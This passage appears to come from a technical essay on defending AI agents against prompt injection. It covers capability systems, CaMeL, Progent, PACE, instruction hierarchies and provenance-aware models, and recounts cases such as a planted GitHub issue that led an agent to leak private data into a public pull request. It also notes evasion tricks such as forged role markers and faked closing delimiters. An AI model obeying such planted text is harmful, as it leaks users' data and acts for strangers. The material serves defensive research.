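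Most systems separate the name of a resource from the right to use it. On Unix, for example, a program gives the name of a file it wants to open, and the operating system checks whether the program's account has permission. The program doesn't specify which of its permissions to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this *ambient authority*, authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user".

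### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how ambient authority caused a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, saved statistics about its use in a file called STAT and debugging information in any file the user named. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to every file in the system directory SYSX so that it could update STAT.

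SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user, and could not specify which it was using for each file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Forbidding the name BILL would not have solved the problem, because SYSX contained other sensitive files. Forbidding the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

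In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and would not need general permission over SYSX. The user would supply a separate capability for the debugging file. A user who could not write to BILL would have no capability to supply for it.

### A public issue and a private repository

An agent that obeys an injection is also a confused deputy. The stranger supplies the request, and the agent supplies the authority.

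Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's MCP server, which lets AI applications work with a user's GitHub account. Invariant, which makes security tools for agents, set up a public repository and several private ones, and planted an issue in the public one. When the test user asked Claude Desktop to look at the public repository's open issues, the agent read the planted issue and fetched information from the private repositories. It then put that information, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public pull request.

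The setup gave the agent enough access for anything the user might request, even when a single request required less. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works through the user's account. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many choose to allow them all. The server's code had no bug, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

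Invariant's suggested fix lets an agent work with only one repository per session. An agent that reads the planted issue has already used the public repository, so the rule blocks any request to a private one. It also blocks legitimate work across repositories, such as checking a public bug report against private test data.

GitHub later added several protections to the server. One, which GitHub (2025) announced in August, scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and keys, but it would not detect a salary. In December, GitHub let users enable individual tools instead of whole groups, so someone who needs only two reading tools can avoid loading the other 25 in their groups. But a tool for reading files still works on every repository the account can reach, whereas a capability would limit both the operation and the repository.

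The December release also added lockdown mode, the author filter based on push access. It could have removed an outsider's planted issue if it covered the tool the agent used. The agent found the planted issue by listing issues. GitHub's announcement names tools that read a single issue and its comments, but none that lists issues.

### Narrow tokens and safe outputs

The simplest way to get some of the benefits of capabilities is to give the agent a narrow access token, a string of characters that software presents to prove its permissions. If Mira's agent has a token for only the calendar repository, no injection can make the agent use that token to read her private repositories.

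Within its limits, a token still gives ambient authority. An agent with a token for two repositories can use both, even for a request that concerns only one. Tokens are also easy to copy, and anyone who obtains one can use it. Miller and colleagues point out that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't give one away by writing it out as text. The three agents in Guan's report gave away their credentials this way.

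GitHub's Agentic Workflows avoids giving the agent a token that can make changes. In the example in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent wants to open an issue:

1. The agent calls a tool with the proposed title and text. The software checks the format and records the request in a file.
2. A separate job receives the file. This job has permission to write issues, but the agent can't access its token.
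3. The job checks the request against the project's limits, cleans the text and opens the issue.

The project also controls where a change can go. According to GitHub's specification, a comment goes to the issue or pull request that started the run unless the project has explicitly allowed the agent to choose another. Without that permission, a planted instruction can't redirect the comment, much as Hardy's user couldn't redirect the debugging output without a capability for the billing file.

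These checks do not ensure that the content is right. According to the specification, an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate text within the configured limits. A permitted comment can also contain private data, as happened in GitLost, so a project needs to restrict what the agent reads as well as what it writes.

### Planning before reading

A project usually sets these limits once, so they have to be broad enough for every task its agent performs. Researchers have built systems that set narrower limits for each request.

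In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. FIDES uses a similar division when it hides data in variables. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a related pattern, *plan-then-execute*, in which the agent writes its whole plan before it reads any outside text.

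CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the plan into a program. Suppose Mira asks an agent to add the calendar file in Sol's comment to the project's tests. The planning model might write:

```
comments = get_comments(issue=214)
file = ask_reader("Copy the file in Sol's comment", comments)
save_file(folder="tests", contents=file)
```

The software then handles the request in these steps:

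1. The planning model writes the program from Mira's request and the list of tools. It does not read the thread.
2. An interpreter, the component that runs the program, executes the first line and tags the comments with their source.
3. The second line sends the comments to the quarantined model. Its answer becomes a value in the program and keeps the comments' tag.
4. Before saving the file, the interpreter checks the tags on each argument against a policy. The policy might accept file contents from the thread but require the folder to come from Mira's request.
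5. If the check passes, the interpreter saves the file.

Willison says these checks are meant to ensure that data goes only to the right places. The tags that CaMeL calls capabilities are labels on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are references that grant access.

Max's comment can't add a line to this program. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection in such a design can't add calls and can only make an answer wrong. For example, the quarantined model might return Max's file instead of Sol's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can change the email's content but not its recipient.

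Without tags, the fixed program can also leak secrets. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the program then sends. Tags let the interpreter recognise the notes and block the message.

Tags that follow only the data don't stop implicit flows. If the program chooses between two actions based on the quarantined model's answer, planted text can make that answer depend on whether a private note contains a 1 or a 0. An outsider who sees which action the program took then learns the digit.

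In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with three models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark. The attack figures below are for whichever type of attack worked best.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen | 48.0% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 35.1% |
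| AgentDojo, DeepSeek | 99.8% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT | 100.0% | 36.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen | 32.5% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek | 19.5% | 5.5% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| AgentDyn, GPT | 19.5% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.0% |

The AgentDojo attack rates for DeepSeek and GPT are surprisingly high for a design in which injected text can't add a call. Some attacks could still succeed by changing a value, but the figures come from a competing team's setup, so they are weak evidence against the design.

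The AgentDyn results may also partly reflect that setup. Still, a plan written before the agent has read anything is poorly suited to tasks like fixing Mira's crash, where the agent discovers the next step as it works.

### Permissions derived from the request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it works but checks every tool call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments. If no rule allows a call, the software blocks it. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it receives any outside text.

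In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, and the model might propose allowing the forwarding too.

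Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval, from a person or under a rule set in advance. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could cause the updates to relax Progent's limits. With the solver check, such a change would need approval.

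The check establishes only that a reduction narrows the policy, not that it is correct. In the example, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy to allow messages only to that account. If planted text supplied the attacker's name at this step, the new policy would allow messages only to the attacker, and it would still pass automatically because the old policy allowed messages to anyone.

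With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Every expansion was approved automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user, so the improvement shows that the model wrote good policies but doesn't test the approval rule. The first policy, without updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests would have needed approval, so asking a person might be practical.

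Progent also depends on receiving the user's real request. In the compaction experiments, a version that derived its policy from a summary could authorise the attacker's payment.

### PACE

PACE is closer to Hardy's idea. It turns the user's authenticated request into capabilities, each limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry date. Text that the agent reads or writes can't create a capability or widen one.

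When the agent proposes a tool call, PACE first freezes the arguments so that nobody can change them after the check. It then uses a description of the tool to list the effects the call would have, and checks whether the capabilities cover each one. In a second check, PACE examines where the data came from to see whether untrusted or secret data could influence an unsafe action.

Li and colleagues tested these two checks separately on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. Each reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero. Agents completed 76.8% of tasks without a defence, 64.6% with the capability check and only 13.6% with the check on data routes. The researchers therefore evaluated a version of PACE in which the capability check can restore calls that the other check has blocked. This makes the agent more useful, but the proof that PACE cuts off dangerous data routes doesn't cover restored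 calls.

On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the most effective type of attack succeeded against PACE in 0% to 8.1% of cases, depending on the model. Agents using PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than undefended agents. The researchers also searched for attacks designed to get past PACE. None succeeded in 30 cases, compared with 21 successes against an undefended agent, but with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

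PACE's effect on task completion is less certain for open-ended tasks. It lowered completion by less than three percentage points on all of AgentDyn, but from 66.7% to 33.3% on the sample used to compare its parts.

### Three cases

An author filter limits whose text reaches the agent, while a capability system checks what a proposed call may do. GitHub Next similarly contrasts its filter, which limits what an agent can view, with safe outputs, which limit what it can export. The table compares a filter with a threshold of `approved` and a capability system with permissions fitted to the task.

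| Case | Author filter | Capability system |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's false bug report leads to a bad edit that the agent is allowed to make | Helps, unless a maintainer endorses the report | Does not prevent the edit |
| A planted request tells the agent to read a private repository | Helps if the filter covers the route and identifies the author | Helps, if the task does not need that repository |
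| A legitimate task needs a value from a stranger's message | Blocks the task until someone endorses the message | Can admit the value and limit its use |

Suppose Max falsely reports that the calendar program swaps the day and month in old files, and Mira's agent changes the code in response. The task requires permission to edit that code, so the edit passes every capability check. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

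An author filter would withhold Max's report. But Mira may assign the issue to the agent because she believes the report too, and her endorsement would let it through. The project then has to rely on its tests and whoever reviews the change. Limited permissions still help by keeping the edit in a pull request until that review.

A token that grants access only to the calendar repository blocks this request for the private repository, even if the planted text comes from Mira's reply, an agent's summary or a maintainer's stolen account. An author filter could let the text through in all three cases.

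If Mira's task does need the private repository, the agent must have permission to read it. Preventing a leak then requires secrecy labels or another limit on where the agent can send the data. A filter still reduces the number of people who can try to misdirect the agent.

Mira wants the agent to add a calendar file to the tests, and the file comes from a comment by Sol, a stranger. The filter hides the file until Mira gives the comment a thumbs-up. CaMeL can copy the file into the test folder without letting its contents determine any other action.

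*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes between using outside text to complete an authorised task and using it to expand the task. If a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to Alice, a search result may supply the report's location, but it may not add another recipient. Conflux is stricter. In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from Ben's report. Conflux allows this only if Ava and Ben are both permitted to update the record. By the same rule, it would refuse to add Sol's file, because Sol isn't permitted to change the project's tests.

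Capabilities are less effective when the value itself could cause harm. Suppose Mira asks the agent to replace the program's holiday download address with the new one in the thread. Sol has posted the right address, and Max has posted a false one. A permission that accepts any address from the thread accepts both. The software could instead require the address to come from a comment a maintainer has endorsed, using the author filter's levels in the capability check. PACT's rules for the origin of each argument could support this requirement.

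### Using both

The two defences complement each other because they fail for different reasons. A filter fails when it attributes a text to the wrong author or when a trusted person endorses something harmful, whereas a capability system fails when the task allows the harmful action.

Li and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why a check before reading can't replace one before acting. They consider two versions of an email add-on that tells the model what to write. One uses a harmless template, and the other tells the model to copy a password into the message. If a reviewer has the same evidence about both versions and must never allow a leak, the reviewer has to keep the check on outgoing messages for both. The same reasoning applies to an author filter, because GitHub records Mira as the author whether her comment contains only her own words or also quotes Max.

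To handle the crash, Mira could give the agent a token for the calendar repository, allow it to open one pull request, set the threshold to `approved`, and endorse Cal's log and Sol's comment. If Max's instruction still arrived in her reply, it could affect the proposed change, but the agent's token would not give it access to her private repositories.

The two defences can also fail together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* notes that users sometimes paste malicious text into their own requests. If Mira did this with Max's comment, a filter would treat the words as hers, and Progent or PACE could derive permissions from them. The single-repository token would still limit the agent, because Mira chose its scope before she wrote the request.

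## Instruction hierarchies and marking sources for the model

Author filters, taint tracking and capability systems all rely on checks outside the model. Another approach leaves Max's comment in the context window and relies on the model to give it less authority than Mira's request. Developers can train the model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which gives priority to more authoritative sources when instructions conflict. They can also mark untrusted text to show the model where it came from.

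If this worked perfectly, Mira's agent could read the whole calendar thread, use Cal's log and Sol's test file as evidence, and ignore Max's instruction, without anyone having to endorse anything.

### The 2024 training method

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to rank the parts of a conversation. System messages from the application's developer came first, then the user's messages, then the model's own output, and last the results of tools such as web search.

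The researchers call a lower-ranked instruction *aligned* if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and *misaligned* if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. The model was supposed to follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it couldn't proceed otherwise. For example, if a developer sets up a car sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should do so.

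They made training examples for both cases:

- **Aligned:** A language model wrote a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. The researchers put the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come in the system message.
- **Misaligned:** The researchers trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

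To make the model resist prompt injections in web pages, the researchers trained a second model to write instructions that fooled the first, and inserted these into search results. They then trained the first model to give the answer it had given before the insertion. This training treated every instruction in a web page as misaligned, which is stricter than the researchers' own definition. Under that definition, a link that tells readers to click for a basketball score is aligned if the user asked about the game.

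Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on all the main attack tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the training had left out, including injections in the results of tools other than the browser. General ability stayed about the same. Training worked much better than a system message that explained the ranking. However, the trained model did worse on two sets of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers also expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

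### Quotations and tool output in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages have no authority. The model should ignore instructions in this material unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

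This handles some quotations better than GitHub's filter does. If Mira types a request to the agent and includes Max's comment as a marked quotation, her words have a user's authority and Max's have none, whereas the filter would give both the same level. If she pastes Max's words without marking them, they look like hers under either system.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged", which suggests that quotations and tool output still have no authority by default. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

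KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use context, including memories, files and tool results. Under this section, a preference the model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. In one of the section's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This is close to the rent case, in which a planted notice gave a different account number for the landlord. An agent following the example would ask the user about the discrepancy, so it would not have to judge from the wording which number was genuine.

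The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully match it.

### Roles show the channel, not the author

None of the five items in the calendar thread has any authority under the Model Spec, because a tool returns the whole thread as one result. Max's instruction ranks the same as Mira's warning that the fix must not alter how existing files open. A model that followed the ranking exactly could use her warning as information, but would not have to obey it.

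Mira can delegate authority by telling the agent to follow what maintainers write in the thread, but the agent then has to identify the maintainers by the names in the tool result, which a stranger can fake.

Higher roles don't reliably identify authors either. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI uses the user role for what end users write and as a general container for other data given to the model. Wallace and colleagues advised developers of summarising tools to put the task in the system message and the third-party text in the user message. Some products insert a summary of a long session as a user message, regardless of who wrote the original text.

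*When Context Gets Root*, a paper from August 2026, explains why such labelling errors matter. It notes that models learn to trust privileged roles even from training data not designed to teach this, because assistants in recorded conversations nearly always obey the system prompt. Once software puts text under a privileged label, the model gives it more influence, and attackers have exploited this by forging role markers inside tool output. Better hierarchy training could make a labelling error more harmful, since a model that defers more reliably to its user would also defer more reliably to a stranger's words labelled as the user's.

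### Finer ranks and author tags

More ranks would help only if the software assigned them by author. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published training method had gone beyond three or four levels, and trains a model on five. It treats violations nearer the top of the hierarchy as more serious. But its levels come from the structure of existing products. A separate rank for web pages or emails would still leave everyone in the calendar thread at the same rank.

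To distinguish Mira from Max, the software would have to pass each comment to the model as a separate item, with a label taken from GitHub's records. The model would also need training on threads in which people of different standing disagree. Simply adding names or trust levels to the text may do little. In the tests by Liao and colleagues described earlier, switching a source between trusted and untrusted rarely changed the model's action.

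Labels based on GitHub's five levels would still be `none` for both Sol and Max. This matters less in a hierarchy than in a filter, because the model can also consider what they wrote, and Max's instruction, unlike Sol's file, has nothing to do with the bug. If Max instead posted a plausible but false test file, the model couldn't detect the problem from the label or from the file's relevance.

### From delimiters to spotlighting

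The simplest way to mark a source is to put *delimiters*, such as a row of symbols, around untrusted text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker who knows the symbols can include the closing ones in the text, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked passage. Using a new random sequence each time makes this harder.

*Spotlighting*, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, also includes methods that mark a passage throughout. For example, the software can replace every space in a web page with an unusual character, so that even a short extract looks different from the user's request. It can also encode the whole passage, which the model then has to decode.

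These methods don't require retraining, so a project can use them with almost any model. But the model receives the marks as part of its ordinary input and may still follow an instruction in the marked text.

### Building the source into the model

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the model itself so that a label from outside the text affects its calculations. They call the result a Provenance-Aware Transformer. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and provenance means origin.) The application gives each token one of four labels, called rings:

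| Ring | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and other text that the application permits |
| 3 | Untrusted outside text |

The label enters the model in two places. First, a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the new design adds a second list for the token's ring:

xᵢ = E_token[tᵢ] + α · E_origin[rᵢ].

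Here tᵢ is the token, rᵢ is its ring, and the number α sets the strength of the origin signal. The model learns α and the origin lists during training.

The label also affects *attention*, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. For token i drawing on token j, the score is

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ].

The first term measures how relevant token j is to token i, using a list of d numbers that the model computes from each token. The second term is new and depends only on the two tokens' rings. The researchers set it to a large negative number when token i is in the model's own output or the user's text and token j is in Ring 3, and to zero otherwise. The final stage of training can then adjust these values.

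The model converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. If B were −5, an untrusted token's weight would be multiplied by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, before the model scaled the weights to add up to 1. As B becomes more negative, the weight approaches zero and the effect approaches that of an author filter. With any finite B, untrusted text keeps some influence, and a high enough relevance score could offset the penalty.

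Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four open-weight models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against one of the larger models, LLaMA-3-8B. The first test set resembles the training data, and the other three contain different tasks and styles of injection.

| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
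| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Random sequence | 15.8% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| Training on injections, ordinary architecture | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Delimiters barely helped on one set, and random sequences made the model more vulnerable on another. Training alone achieved most of the improvement on LLaMA. The new architecture mattered more for Mistral-7B, where it reduced the attack success rate on PI-Attack from 17.8% with training alone to 0.03%.

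Most of the protection comes from the attention term. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished LLaMA model, 68% to 90% of attacks succeeded, far more than against the original model.

They also tried two automated attacks that used the model's weights to search for effective wording. One succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% against the undefended model. The other succeeded 1.6% of the time according to the paper's table, or 0.9% according to its text, compared with about 48% without a defence. Both are general methods from earlier work, so an attack designed around the ring labels might do better.

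### The labels in those tests

These results depend on unusually precise labels. To make their main data set, the researchers inserted an injection into a permitted passage and labelled only the injection as Ring 3, so the labels marked exactly the words the model should disregard. A real application can't single out the attack this way, so it would have to label all text from strangers as Ring 3, including Sol's file.

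Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate text in Ring 3 just as it suppresses an attack. Mira's agent could therefore lose most of what Sol wrote, which is the main problem that ranking is supposed to avoid. Zhang and colleagues' usefulness test doesn't measure this loss, because it covers general requests and not work with untrusted documents. In the test's length-corrected results, a judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 43% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

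The researchers suggest adding more rings, or suppressing sources of mixed trust only moderately and using a detector to find suspicious passages. Either change could help with the calendar thread, but the researchers haven't tested them. The design also requires changing and retraining the model, so a project that uses a hosted model can't add it.

### Attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of injections doesn't show how well a defence will work against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of twelve published defences, tuned its attacks to each one and got past them, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in their original evaluations. The twelve included defences that rely on prompting, training or detection.

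The same problem affects results for current models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too high on the common robustness tests for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to search for new attacks, and it uses those attacks to make its other models more robust. GPT-Red was trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

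Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports figures that OpenAI published in October for GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as web pages. Indirect attacks are the relevant kind for an agent that reads a public thread.

A failure rate of 2.87% is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can post more comments with little effort. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some wordings may work every time and others never. An attacker who can test privately would look for a wording that works and post only that.

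### What each approach guarantees

An author filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the model. Let F(c) be what remains of a thread c after filtering. If two threads c and c′ differ only in items that the filter removes, then F(c) = F(c′), and so for every possible output y

P(y | F(c)) = P(y | F(c′)).

Max can't change the agent's behaviour by rewriting a comment that the filter removes. This guarantee covers only the removed copy, so Max's words can still reach the agent through Mira's reply.

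The 2024 training method similarly aims to make a model answer as if it had never seen a misaligned instruction. But the model has to read the instruction to decide whether it is misaligned, and a new wording may change that decision. Hierarchy training can make successful attacks rarer, but it can't guarantee that misaligned instructions have no effect. It also doesn't limit the effect of false information in text the model is supposed to read.

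The table compares the approaches on the calendar thread. "Should" marks behaviour that depends on the model's training.

| Text | Author filter at `approved` | Hierarchy based on roles | Hierarchy with author labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's warning | The agent can follow it | The agent can use it as information | The agent can follow it |
| Cal's log and Sol's file | The agent never sees them | The agent can use them as evidence | The agent can use them as evidence |
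| Max's comment | The agent never sees it | The agent should ignore the instruction | The agent should ignore the instruction |
| Max's words in Mira's reply | The agent reads them with Mira's authority | The agent should ignore the instruction | The agent should ignore the instruction, if the label separates the quotation from her words |

The case for ranking is strongest when an agent's job is mostly reading outside text. A triage agent, for example, has to read strangers' reports, so a filter can remove almost nothing, but a model with good hierarchy training will still resist most injections in those reports. The model can also follow harmless suggestions that a stricter rule would exclude, such as trying the import with a smaller file.

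Relying on ranking alone is hard to justify when a single mistake could expose a key or change a released program. The proofs described earlier show that wording alone can't distinguish identical text from different authors. Reliable labels solve that problem, but the model still has to act on them correctly every time.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that a check outside the model can't select the right action from several permitted ones using only permissions and authorship. Two tasks may involve the same people and permissions but require different actions, so something has to interpret the request. In their view, a useful agent needs an outside check to decide which actions are permissible and a model to choose among them.

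### Giving the model an author filter's labels

An author filter already calculates the integrity level L(x) of each item, and could pass it to the model along with the text. A project could then set a reading threshold m and a higher threshold n for giving instructions:

- If L(x) ≥ n, the agent may treat x as a source of instructions.
- If m ≤ L(x) < n, the agent should use x only as evidence.
- If L(x) < m, the filter removes x.

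With m at `unapproved` and n at `approved`, Mira's agent could follow her warning and use Cal's log as evidence, and would never see Max's own comment. The filter would also remove Sol's file. Mira could restore it with a thumbs-up, but under GitHub's rules that would raise Sol's comment to `approved`, which would let Sol give the agent instructions. The project would need a second kind of endorsement that raises a comment only to the evidence level.

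The software could also label quoted lines as evidence instead of deleting them. If Mira quotes Max's question and answers "yes, but only for new files", the agent would then see what she was answering. Max's words would remain in the context, though, so a project with more at stake should still remove them.

For current hosted models, software could approximate these labels with the existing roles. It could put Mira's own comments in user messages and leave Cal's log in a tool result. It would first have to get each comment's author from GitHub's records and separate out any quoted text. Otherwise, it would present Max's words as a direct request from Mira, which a well-trained model is more likely to obey.
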